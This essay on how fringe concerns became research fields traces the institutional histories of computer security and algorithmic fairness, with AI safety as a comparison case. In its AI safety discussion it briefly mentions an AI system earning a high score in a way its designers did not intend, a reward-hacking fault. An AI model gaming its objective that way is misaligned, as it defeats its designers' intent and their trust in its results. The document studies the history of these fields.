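# How fringe concerns became research fields: computer security, algorithmic fairness, climate, nuclear risk and AI safety

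## What it takes for a fringe concern to become a research field

Computer security, algorithmic fairness, climate science, nuclear-risk science and AI safety all began on the margins. In each, a few people started working on a danger or an effect that better-placed colleagues considered premature, unscientific or someone else's responsibility. Universities now teach all five, and governments take advice from people in each. The fields became established in different ways, and some may have given up part of the original problem in the process.

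### What the founders feared

Computer security became a concern when people began sharing computers. By the late 1960s the US military had computers that many people used at once, and officials worried that one user could reach another's secrets. A task force led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the military, studied the problem and produced an 81-page report, which Valeros (2026) describes in *The WARE Report (1970)*. Universities were slower to accept security as a research subject. Eugene Spafford, who became one of the field's best-known professors, recalls in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* that his advisers saw no future in applied security research.

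The founders of algorithmic fairness feared that software scoring people for loans, jobs or bail would discriminate by race or sex while looking neutral. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formalisation of AI ethics, the wider area that includes fairness, to the mid-2010s. At first, many machine-learning researchers thought fairness was a legal or social question with little technical content.

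Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, told the Royal Meteorological Society in 1938 that carbon dioxide from burning fuel was already warming the climate. Most of the professionals who discussed his paper doubted it. Callendar himself expected the warming to do good, so climate science is unusual among these fields in that the claim came before the fear.

Nuclear-risk science has two branches. In the first, engineers tried to estimate how likely a severe reactor accident was, at a time when many designers thought such accidents too improbable to analyse. In the second, a group of atmospheric scientists argued in 1983 that smoke from burning cities could chill the planet after a nuclear war. Some other scientists thought the models behind this "nuclear winter" were too crude and the publicity around it too political.

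AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes an early form of this worry from a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote of a coming "dominance of the machine". The present field owes more to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently.

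### Standing, problem focus and problem drift

Standing is the acceptance of a research area as serious. It can't be observed directly, but there are signs of it. Universities create posts for people who work on the subject, conferences and journals publish their papers, several unconnected sources fund the work, and researchers in nearby disciplines read and cite it. Evidence from publication has to be interpreted carefully, because a field may run its own conference or journal (a dedicated venue) or publish through its host discipline, the established field whose approval it seeks. For AI safety and algorithmic fairness, the host is machine learning.

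These traces need not appear together. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes an AI safety community with no conference of its own, although workshops on the subject had become regular at the large AI conferences. By the time Transformer surveyed the field, applications to one of its main training programmes had grown about twentyfold in three years. Yet US federal agencies still had little interest in alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend), and most organisations in the field depended on donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. One of those donors, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, had given more than $205 million since January 2024. A large sum from one circle of donors is weaker evidence of a field's standing than a smaller sum from several, because it may reflect only how strongly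 that circle believes in the cause.

Problem focus is how closely a field's later work matches the problem its founders set out to solve. A researcher can assess it by comparing that work with a founding statement of the problem. For computer security, the Ware report can serve as that statement. CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, recalls that most academic work of the 1970s and 1980s concentrated on formal methods (mathematical proofs that a system behaves as specified), authentication models and cryptography. Researchers can use the report to debate whether those topics covered what worried Ware's task force.

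Whether the breadth of AI safety research is a loss of focus depends on which text one treats as the field's founding statement. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed papers, found work on a wide range of risks, and treats that breadth as a challenge to the view that the field is mainly about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing on existential risk, which a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, then turned into five technical problems. A study of image classifiers that fail on unfamiliar pictures is far from Bostrom's subject, but it addresses one of those five problems, robustness to changed conditions.

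Problem drift is the movement of a field's work away from its founding problem towards what is easier to publish, fund or approve. A field can also move because the danger has changed, which is not drift. Spafford told Computerwoche that computing had already outgrown the controlled mainframe by 1988, when a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disabled much of the early internet. A researcher who still worked only on mainframes that year would have stayed focused on the original problem but missed the danger to networks. Identifying drift therefore requires evidence that the work changed and that it did so more because of convenience than because the danger had changed.

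### The theory of scientific/intellectual movements

The standard account of how newcomers change a discipline is *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, by the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005). It defines such a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scientists or intellectuals. If nobody objects to an idea, its supporters are doing ordinary science and do not need a movement. A movement in this sense is also political, because its members want some of the discipline's jobs, money and attention to go to something new. Movements end either because they fail or because their programme becomes routine.

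Frickel and Gross offer four propositions about what tends to happen, other things being equal. They argue that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people have a complaint against the main tendencies of their field. Breaking with the mainstream puts a career at risk, and an established scholar can often take that risk more safely than a doctoral student. They also doubt that ambition alone would lead anyone to take it, which is why they emphasize a real grievance. One of their cases is Harold Garfinkel, whose opposition to Talcott Parsons, the dominant American sociologist of the mid-century, gave rise to ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make sense of everyday life.

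Success then depends on resources, chiefly money and places to publish, but also jobs, prestige and organisations. The Ware report had only some of these. It had official backing, and Ware (2000), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, credits it with launching computer security inside the Defense Department. But it was classified for nine years, until RAND republished it in 1979, which made it a poor foundation for an open academic literature.

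A movement also needs places where its members repeatedly meet possible recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and graduate departments. Around 1980 Dorothy Denning began a graduate class in cryptography at Purdue, using her own textbook, and according to CERIAS the university still teaches it. Even one class like this introduces new students every year to someone who thinks the subject is worth a career.

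The remaining proposition is that participants must frame their ideas to connect with what people in the target field already care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did this by restating a worry about superhuman machines as faults that a machine-learning engineer could recognise, such as a system that earns a high score in a way its designers did not want.

The essay *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects to the label "general theory" for Frickel and Gross's propositions. According to the essay, they offer generalisations about helpful conditions and only sketch how particular institutions and networks produced a particular change. The proposition about framing is also hard to test. If the only sign that a frame resonated is that the movement succeeded, no case could disprove the proposition, so a fair test has to judge the frame before the outcome is known. The claims about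 status, money and recruiting are easier to check, since a researcher can record who had a chair or a grant in a given year.

Many new fields want to join the establishment more than to overturn it. Hambrick and Chen (2008), in *New academic fields as admittance-seeking social movements*, studied the rise of strategic management within business schools and identified three elements of the process: differentiation, mobilisation and legitimacy building. Differentiation and legitimacy are in tension, because a field has to be distinct enough to need its own posts but familiar enough for neighbouring fields to respect it. One way to become familiar is to work on the neighbours' problems, so seeking legitimacy could cause a field to drift from its original concerns.

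### Boundary work

Newcomers also face people who say their work is not science. The sociologist Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, called this boundary work. Scientists attribute chosen qualities to science to set it apart from a rival. They do this to extend their authority into someone else's territory, to keep rivals out, or to protect their independence from government and industry.

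Scientists emphasize different qualities of science depending on what they are contrasting it with. John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for science in Victorian Britain, called science empirical and useful when he contrasted it with religion. When he contrasted it with engineering, he called it theoretical and praised it as a form of culture that needed no practical use. Gieryn doesn't accuse him of bad faith, because science has all these qualities and Tyndall emphasized the ones that suited his argument.

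Phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal character, lost such a contest, by Gieryn's account. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists and their allies accused its champion, George Combe, of having religious and political ambitions, proposing theories too vague to refute, and bypassing experts to appeal to the public. Combe answered that experts had rejected Galileo too. He failed to win the university's chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a section, so he had neither a post nor a place to recruit. Some phrenological ideas later entered physiological psychology, but Combe remained outside the scientific community.

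Critics could bring much the same charges against a newcomer who was right as against phrenology, which was wrong. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that academics were suspicious of AI safety in the way people are suspicious of someone recruiting for a religion. Such a remark is good evidence of how academics regarded the field, but little evidence of whether the danger is real.

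New fields also set their own boundaries. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that people in AI safety often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to their subject or outside it. They argue that any project aimed at reducing harm from AI systems should count as AI safety. The choice of definition affects who gets funding and who speaks to governments as an expert. It also affects any attempt to measure whether the field has stayed focused, because under a definition this broad, very little safety-minded work could count as drift.

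### A recipe still under development

In 2014 MIRI, then a small institute seeking academic acceptance for its own concern, interviewed Frickel about the theory (Muehlhauser 2014, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*). Asked who besides sociologists might use such research, Frickel replied that, as a recipe for changing a field, it was "still under development". He thought its most likely users were academics who wanted to redirect research in their own disciplines. He also said it was largely a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, good ideas are necessary, but the ones that win are those whose champions organise support. His example was the American dispute over climate change, where opponents of climate policy organised first and scientists with sound data had to learn to do the same.

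### What each kind of evidence can show

Frickel also told Muehlhauser that most work on the theory consists of case studies, which by design don't yield general conclusions. A history can trace a mechanism step by step, from a grievance to a meeting to a grant, but it covers only one case and is often told by the people who won. Spafford's story about his advisers is a recollection published twenty years after the worm, by which time events had proved him right. *An Interview with Eugene H. Spafford* (Yost 2013) covers his career at much greater length, but it is still one participant's memory. Comparisons across cases, such as a later study of ten technology fields, can show whether a condition present in the successes was also present in the failures, but they provide less detail about each case.

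Before-and-after accounts of a shock give a date to work from, but they can't alone separate the shock's effects from those of other changes at the time. The Morris worm persuaded many people that security needed a more practical approach, but the spread of networks had been adding to the reasons for one for years and might have persuaded them without the worm.

Funding records show who paid, how much and when, but not whether researchers would have done the work without the money.

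Paper counts can cover more work than any historian could read, but they don't show why the work was done. Two people may write near-identical papers on robustness, one from fear of human extinction and the other to improve a car's camera. A reviewer can record the motive stated in a paper, but authors state motives with referees in mind. Counts also depend on which publications are included. *AI Safety for Everyone* covers peer-reviewed work, whereas Transformer reports that many alignment researchers publish first, or only, on preprint servers and web forums. If those researchers worry more than average about existential risk, which seems likely, a count of peer-reviewed papers will make the field look broader than it is.

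Surveys measure belief more directly, but they record only what people are willing to say, and they miss people who don't answer. The wording of the questions also limits what they can show. A poll finding that Americans trust scientists in general doesn't show whether they trust climate modellers or AI safety researchers.

Experiments are the best way to isolate a cause. A researcher can show one randomly chosen group of readers a scientist who makes a policy recommendation, show another group the same scientist without it, and compare how credible each group finds her. Any sizeable difference must come from the recommendation. But these readers spend a few minutes reading about an invented scientist and have nothing at stake, while a real field's standing depends on colleagues who have known its members for years and may be competing with them for the same jobs.

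## Computer security: from classified reports to a university subject

The US Department of Defense was paying for computer security research years before most universities wanted to teach the subject. It wanted people with different security clearances to share its expensive computers, and needed someone to work out how. Its money made the field possible, and its idea of security shaped what researchers studied for about twenty years. Hackers began without official backing and won acceptance in the 1990s.

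### The problem the military set

In the early 1960s a typical computer ran one person's program at a time. Time-sharing let many people use a machine at once from separate terminals, with their programs and data together in its main memory. University engineers worried mainly that one program would overwrite another. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, recall that one pioneering system at Edinburgh still admitted users with a four-letter password in the late 1980s. The armed services needed stricter security because they also had to guard against spies.

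Willis Ware brought concerns about computer security to a public audience at a computing conference in the spring of 1967. He opened a special session, then gave the floor to Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency, whose staff seldom disclosed where they worked. Peters told the audience to assume that users' programs were hostile. He argued that a secure machine had to stop one user from reading another's data as well as from overwriting it. Some authority also had to certify that the machine did this, which would be practical only if the security-critical code was small.

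Practitioners and historians usually date the field from that session and the Ware report. *Computer Security Discourse at RAND, SDC, and NSA (1958-1970)* (Misa, 2016) revises this account using newly declassified sources and oral histories. The builders of two earlier time-sharing systems, one of them the NSA's own, had already faced the problem. *Computer Security, Part 2* (Yost, 2016) adds that this experience explains why Ware and Peters understood it so well by 1967. The people who announced the new subject were therefore well-placed insiders, as Frickel and Gross would predict, although their standing came more from defence than from universities.

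Later that year the Defense Department discovered it had no policy on shared computers when a contractor proposed selling commercial users time on a machine it was using for a classified aircraft project. The department set up Ware's task force, with members from the NSA, the CIA, defence companies and universities, and classified its February 1970 report as Confidential. According to the notice on the original edition, any well-stocked technical library already held the information, but readers might have taken the report for official policy. The Pentagon's research agency declassified it in October 1975, but Ware explained in the 1979 reissue that civil agencies and industry at large had generally not had access to it.

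The task force concluded that existing technology could protect secrets in a closed system, where every user had a clearance and every terminal and line was protected, but not in an open one. It warned that software alone would not be enough and that the problem would spread beyond the Defense Department. But its detailed proposals dealt mostly with access control, the rules about who may see what. Ware explained in a 1987 paper for RAND that this was because security for classified documents on paper involves little beyond access control.

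Major Roger Schell of the Air Force thought Ware's group had listed problems but offered almost no solutions. In 1972 he commissioned another panel, three of whose ten members had also served on Ware's task force. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported its findings. The panel worried most about the "malicious user", someone with legitimate access who writes a program to seize control of the machine. Manufacturers had designed their systems to contain accidents and had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic. Every known "tiger team", a group that tests a system by trying to break into it, had succeeded. The panel added that a failed attempt would have proved little, because the result depended on the team's skill.

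The panel asked for an $8 million research programme and estimated that inefficient computing cost the Air Force $100 million a year. It also complained that researchers funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, were choosing problems that interested them and neglecting the one the Air Force needed to solve. This early accusation of something like problem drift came from the sponsor's side, before the field had its own conference.

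### A mathematical definition of secrecy

Schell's solution was a security kernel, a small core of software through which every request for data had to pass. If the kernel was correct, mistakes in the rest of the operating system would not expose secrets. A demonstration kernel that the Mitre Corporation built for the Air Force had only about 1,000 instructions.

Proving a kernel correct required a definition of what it should do. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of Mitre wrote the one that came to dominate the field. In simplified form, it gives every user and file a level *L*, from unclassified up to top secret. A program working for user *u* may read file *f* only if *L(u) ≥ L(f)*. Military clerks already followed this rule for paper documents. Bell and LaPadula added a rule about copying, which lets a program read file *f* while it can write to file *g* only if *L(g) ≥ L(f)*.

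The copying rule was a defence against Trojan horses, programs that do a useful job while secretly breaking the security rules. Suppose an officer with a secret clearance runs a text editor that an enemy has altered. The editor can read the same secret files he can. Without the copying rule, it could also copy their contents into an unclassified file that anyone could read.

Bell and LaPadula then proved that security under their definition is inductive. If a system starts in a secure state, and every permitted change leads from one secure state to another, it stays secure however long it runs. The designer therefore only has to check that each kernel operation obeys the rules, rather than imagine every possible attack. Schell said this raised the work above "a mere game of wits with an attacker".

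Real machines did not fit the model exactly. A program that runs a shared printer has to handle documents at every classification level, so designers had to exempt it from the copying rule and then show separately that it was trustworthy. Programs could also signal to each other through "covert channels" that the model did not cover. For example, many systems refuse changes to a file while someone is reading it. A top-secret program can send a message by reading an unclassified file at some moments and not at others. An uncleared program that keeps trying to change the file learns one binary digit from whether each attempt succeeds. Designers could slow such leaks but could not remove them all.

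In 1985, John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory challenged the definition itself. He described a system that answers any request by reducing every user and file to the lowest level, and claimed that Bell and LaPadula's theorem held for this system even though it protected nothing. Twelve years later, MacKenzie and Pottinger wrote that it was still controversial whether he had refuted the model.

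### A conference and a rulebook

In 1980 the field gained its own conference, the Symposium on Security and Privacy, sponsored by the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Neumann, Bishop and colleagues list 46 participants in *Reflections on the 30th Anniversary of the IEEE Symposium* and recall that Stan Ames and George Davida organised it "more or less by the seat of their pants". Several inventors of modern cryptography attended, including Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Adi Shamir. They did not mix easily with the people who built operating systems, and at two early meetings they left a systems session to talk among themselves. By 1984 the IEEE was producing the proceedings in time for the event, and the organisers were starting to refine how they reviewed papers.

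Funding still came from very few places. Neumann and colleagues name an Air Force group, the NSA, a naval organisation, the National Bureau of Standards and ARPA, all part of the US government, as more or less the only relevant funders before 1980. The Air Force's effort suddenly lost its funding in 1976, and the field had trouble recovering. The NSA did not let the researchers it funded openly acknowledge its support.

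Stephen Walker, who led the Pentagon's work on computer security from 1978, wanted companies to build secure systems as ordinary products and a government centre to grade them. He suggested putting the centre in the civilian Bureau of Standards, but the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said he would go to the President to prevent it, and the centre went to the NSA. The centre's grading criteria, known as the Orange Book from the colour of the cover, reached a final draft in 1983 and appeared in definitive form in 1985.

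| Division | What a system had to offer |
|---|---|
| D | Little or no protection |
| C | Records of use, and files whose owners decide who may see them |
| B | Classification labels and compulsory rules, for users with different clearances |
| A | A proof, with approved software, that the design matches a formal model of security |

Even the top grade required a proof only about the design. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had created one of the leading theorem-proving programs, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" because nobody had shown that the running code matched the design. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that proofs about code are irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that the quickest benefit came from finding flaws in designs. Proving code was also slow. Specialists working on one program of just over 4,000 lines verified perhaps two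 to six lines per working day. Probably fewer than 200 people had the necessary training.

The symposium's programme showed the same preference for proof. Neumann and colleagues jokingly call this "Formal Methodism", and they think it took hold in 1984 and 1985 and began to lose its dominance in 1989, when papers on viruses and the Morris worm arrived. Eugene Spafford told Yost that the people who warned him against a career in security made exceptions only for cryptography and formal methods. He also recalls submitting a paper around 1992 on Tripwire, a program that detects tampering with files. The reviewers asked why he was sending them something that he had built and that worked. His memory of the rejection may exaggerate the symposium's preference, since in 1990 it had accepted a paper on a practical network intrusion detector that people were still using twenty years later.

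### What the military definition left out

The military definition of security was narrower than the founders' list of dangers. In the memo that accompanied the 1970 report, Ware's task force listed "denial of use to legitimate users" alongside outside attack, accidental disclosure and internal subversion. But according to Neumann and colleagues, researchers mostly ignored denial of service until Virgil Gligor presented a paper on it at the 1983 symposium. Carl Landwehr, who surveyed the formal models of security, explained that they concerned military security because the need had been more apparent in the military than in industry.

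Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that for companies managing their operations and assets, the main concern is instead integrity, meaning that nobody alters records improperly. A payroll clerk may be entitled to see every salary in the firm, but she could do harm by changing one. Accountants guard against this by limiting how anyone can alter a record and by splitting the work of making a payment between people who check each other. Ranking users and files by clearance level cannot express either precaution, so Clark and Wilson concluded that systems needed separate mechanisms for integrity.

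The military side did listen, and in October 1987 the NSA's computer security centre co-sponsored a workshop in response to the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. A few weeks later, Ware (1987) asked in *Computer Security Policy Issues* whether the defence and commercial worlds could share objectives when they faced different threats. Mitre's modellers had already worked on integrity in the early 1970s, but it had never received as much attention as secrecy.

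Customers were harder to win over. MacKenzie and Pottinger found that banks and other civilian users wanted roughly what Division C offered and had little use for the higher grades. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach the top grade, sold fewer than 30 copies. The computer maker DEC spent most of the 1980s on a secure kernel that its developers thought could earn the same grade, then cancelled it because the manager responsible thought the market was too small. Evaluation could take years, so certified machines were late and expensive, and even government departments often chose newer, less secure ones. By the mid-1990s computing had moved from shared mainframes to networks, Bell and LaPadula's model was no longer dominant, and researchers no longer agreed on the field's main problem.

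### How hackers became security experts

The hackers who gathered on dial-up bulletin boards in the 1980s knew how to break into computers, though they had no clearances and usually no academic posts. In the 1990s, some of them turned this skill into a profession. Goerzen and Coleman (2022), in *Wearing Many Hats*, reconstruct the change from archives and dozens of interviews. They credit it to the open publication of security flaws and a deliberate effort to change the hacker's public image.

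Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin started in November 1993, was the main place to publish security flaws openly. Many administrators found the official advisories from Carnegie Mellon University's emergency response team too vague to use. On Bugtraq anyone could post the full details of a flaw, and people at NASA and Mitre were soon discussing them with hackers. Supporters of this "full disclosure" believed it forced companies to fix their software and let administrators protect themselves in the meantime. Opponents said it armed attackers and amounted to extortion. A sceptical columnist in the magazine of USENIX, an association for computing professionals, called full disclosure one of the field's "cherished ideologies".

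Microsoft became the main target. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, which Microsoft was selling as a secure system. The company denied that this was a security flaw. *From subversives to CEOs*, an abridged version of Goerzen and Coleman's history, describes a dinner in Las Vegas that summer where Microsoft staff met three of their loudest critics. One of them, Peiter "Mudge" Zatko of the Boston group L0pht, nearly walked out. In 1998 another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, publicised a program for controlling other people's Windows machines and invited the public to judge whether the hackers or Microsoft looked worse.

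Microsoft replied that its software would be safe if the authorities dealt with hackers. This resembles the boundary work that Gieryn describes, with a company in place of a scientific establishment. The hackers responded by drawing their own boundaries between "white hats", who looked for flaws to fix them, "black hats", who exploited them, and "grey hats" in between. Many also began using their real names. Zatko met company executives and elected officials, and in 2000 the L0pht merged with a new security firm, @stake. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company later hired people from the hacker scene.

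Most of this account comes from people who benefited from the events it describes. Adam Shostack, who was present for many of those events, praised the account's accuracy in *Wearing Many Hats*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, but he was a participant too. The dot-com boom and the attacks of 11 September 2001 also raised demand for anyone who understood computer break-ins. Goerzen and Coleman accept this and argue that the hackers' earlier work made them credible when the demand came. That seems plausible, since an employer in 2001 could look up years of an applicant's published findings.

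This acceptance may have made the profession less willing to challenge industry. In *Hacking Security*, an essay for the magazine *Logic*, Goerzen and Coleman argue that the hackers who entered industry in the 2000s "lost their oppositional edge". They point out that companies seldom pay their researchers to investigate whether the business model is itself the danger. They don't measure this loss, and they have a reason to stress it because their essay calls for more confrontation. The essay also describes many people who stayed outside industry. Citizen Lab, founded at the University of Toronto in 2001, used the same technical methods to investigate abuses of power by states and companies. The hired hackers also kept some leverage, because the rules they negotiated with software companies still allowed them to publish a flaw if the company ignored it.

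### Stamos and the problem of abuse

In August 2019, Alex Stamos, who had worked at @stake and later as Facebook's chief security officer, criticised the whole field in his keynote at the USENIX Security Symposium, an academic conference. According to Goerzen and Coleman, he said that the vast majority of people harmed by technology suffer from "abuse", which he defined as "the technically correct use of the products we build, to cause harm". He drew a triangle, labelled the small tip "InfoSec" and the large base "Abuse", and said that everyone in the room had devoted their lives to the tip.

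Goerzen and Coleman count child sexual abuse material, trolling and vengeful men who harass their former partners among these dangers. Their main example is the massacre at a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, five months before the talk. The gunman broadcast the first seventeen minutes on Facebook, which let any user broadcast live. He did not need to break into anything, and traditional security research had little to offer on how to stop him.

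Stamos's triangle does not measure the harms, and there is no agreed way to add harassment and bank fraud on one scale. Stamos could be wrong about the proportions and still be right that the field had neglected these harms. Whether the neglect counts as problem drift depends on whom one treats as the field's founders. Ware's task force set out to protect classified information and never promised to prevent harassment, so by its standard the danger changed and the field was slow to respond. The hackers of the 1990s said they were defending ordinary users, and by that standard a profession concerned almost entirely with technical flaws looks more as if it has drifted.

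Schell's work suggests that a narrow definition of security was useful. By 1972 people had spent millions of dollars patching systems that tiger teams then broke into anyway, and no one could say what would count as success. A narrow definition gave researchers something to prove. They could also see where they had failed, because they could recognise covert channels as a distinct problem only once they had a model that left them out. The hackers benefited from narrowness too, since a flaw in Windows either let an intruder in or didn't, and Microsoft could repair it. Abuse is much harder to define, since the same video can be propaganda on one page and news on another. When people demanded after the Christchurch attacks that internet companies cut off an extremist forum, Stamos himself wanted standards for judging the intention behind content before companies acted.

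This reply is more convincing for the 1970s than for 2019. Schell's researchers were few, had one main sponsor and lacked even a basic theory, so they had good reason to begin with a problem they could state exactly. When Stamos spoke, analysts valued the security industry at about $170 billion, and it could probably afford to study some harms it could not yet define.

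## Algorithmic fairness: a separate conference or a place within machine learning

Researchers in algorithmic fairness had no military sponsor to define their problem, and they never agreed on a definition themselves. Some of their most admired early results are proofs that reasonable definitions of fairness conflict, and these proofs won the subject respect in machine learning. Even so, a little over three years after their first workshop, researchers in the field started their own conference, with lawyers and social scientists on the programme. They still disagree about what the field gained and lost by having a separate conference.

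### From a workshop to FAccT

The field's first regular meeting was a workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, or FAT/ML. It began in 2014 at the conference now called NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) lists later editions at two other big conferences, ICML and KDD, and describes the original concern as fairness in machine-learning models. The workshop gave fairness researchers a place to meet within machine learning but no say over which papers the main conference accepted, and main-conference papers did more for a researcher's career.

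The first stand-alone conference, FAT*, met on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school. The asterisk stood for the several workshops the conference grew out of. In a press release on the conference's website, the organisers said they expected over 450 people, 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials, with funding from foundations and technology companies. The programme committee gave its two best-paper awards to a mathematical study of how much accuracy a classifier must lose to be fair and a case study of software that helps a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania screen its calls. In 2019 the conference affiliated with the ACM, a professional society for computing, and it became FAccT after its 2020 meeting.

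The conference has grown quickly since. It received 725 submissions in 2024 and 812 in 2025, when it accepted 218, according to FAccT (2025). For the June 2026 meeting in Montréal, it received 985 submissions and accepted 325, about nineteen times as many as in its first year, according to FAccT (2026). But the number of reviewers fell from almost 700 in 2025 to 640 in 2026, and the 2026 chairs had to reassign work when some reviewers stopped responding.

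### A risk score and a theorem

The field's best-known case came in May 2016, about a year and a half after the first workshop, when the investigative news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, a study of COMPAS. This program, made by the company Northpointe, scores defendants on how likely they are to commit another crime. *Machine Bias* compared people's scores with their later arrests. Within two years, police had rearrested 61 per cent of those the program considered likely to reoffend. COMPAS made mistakes about black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but of different kinds. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* (2017), which summarises the finding for some 10,000 people in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS was twice as likely to wrongly label black defendants as higher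 risk, while white defendants with low scores were far more likely to face new charges than black defendants with similar scores.

Northpointe denied the charge because it had designed COMPAS scores to be about 60 per cent accurate for both races. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected the accusation in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Academics joined the debate, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the controversy when it upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing. A group of researchers writing in The Washington Post (2016) argued that the technical dispute had an underlying ethical question about what it means for an algorithm to be fair.

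Four quantities explain how Northpointe and ProPublica could both have correct figures. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group who reoffend. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend, which is roughly what Northpointe had equalised. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders not labelled high risk. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk, which was the main subject of ProPublica's complaint.

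In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend and the score correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so the number of wrong flags is *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people differ only in their base rates, and a score has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in each group.

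| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 0.40 | 120/700 ≈ 0.17 |

A high-risk label is right 60 per cent of the time in both groups, but someone in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to receive one as a similar person in group B. A designer could equalise the false positive rates by raising group B's to 0.40 and leaving its false negative rate unchanged. The score would then wrongly flag 280 people in group B, and only 39 per cent of that group's high-risk labels would be right. If a score catches at least some reoffenders, the reliability of its high-risk labels, its false positive rate and its false negative rate can all match across groups only if the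 groups have the same base rate of reoffending or the score never flags anyone wrongly.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017. The year before, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar conflict for scores that give probabilities rather than labels.

The theorem has also held up better than the data behind the dispute. In *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had applied a cut-off date to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. The error raised the apparent two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent and distorted the predictive values. It hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did. ProPublica's central finding, which rested on those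 two rates, therefore survived the correction.

Computer scientists could work on this problem without a court's cooperation or Northpointe's code. ProPublica's data were public, the definitions were short, and the answer surprised people. Benthall, in *Critical reflections on FAT* 2018*, adds that computer scientists traditionally prize impossibility results. By his count they already had 21 definitions of fairness. In Frickel and Gross's terms, the theorem framed discrimination as something the host discipline cared about, and it brought in high-status people such as Kleinberg, a leading theorist. The theorem cannot explain why the field began, because the workshop was already running, but it helps explain why so many people joined later.

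### What the formulas leave out

Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three colleagues made the best-known criticism of this work in a paper for the 2019 conference, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Computer scientists work by abstraction, which means treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. Selbst and his colleagues argued that this fails for fairness, which depends on the people and rules around the software. A risk score may satisfy a fairness formula while judges follow it for some defendants and overrule it for others. A tool that is fair in one setting may be unfair in another, and installing it changes how people behave. Sometimes the best response to a problem involves no software. Selbst and his colleagues also argued that mathematics could not settle what fairness means, because people contest its meaning in courts and politics.

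In the COMPAS example, the formula takes *p* as given, but ProPublica's figures recorded arrests, which depend on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who commits crimes. If the main injustice in a county is its policing, it appears in the equation only as a larger *p*.

Benthall made a related complaint about the 2018 conference, where he saw a "mathematization of ethics" and well-meaning people looking for technical fixes to economic and social problems. Few papers criticised the large technology companies directly, and many looked at software that city governments use. His most telling example is a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who showed that commercial face-analysis systems were less accurate for women and for darker-skinned people, and least accurate for darker-skinned women. They proudly reported that some of the companies had since improved their products.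 Some of the audience considered this a victory, but others were reluctant to applaud a more accurate surveillance tool.

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) provides good evidence that the early field was narrow. It classified the 224 papers from the 2018 to 2021 conferences, allowing each paper several topics. Fairness came up in 69 per cent of them, and accountability and transparency in 26 per cent each. Most of the fairness papers concerned unequal outcomes between social groups, and few asked whether a procedure was fair. Work on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards and included little on regulation. Of the 75 papers that used existing data, about 17 per cent used COMPAS. Only 23 of the 224 papers gathered original data.

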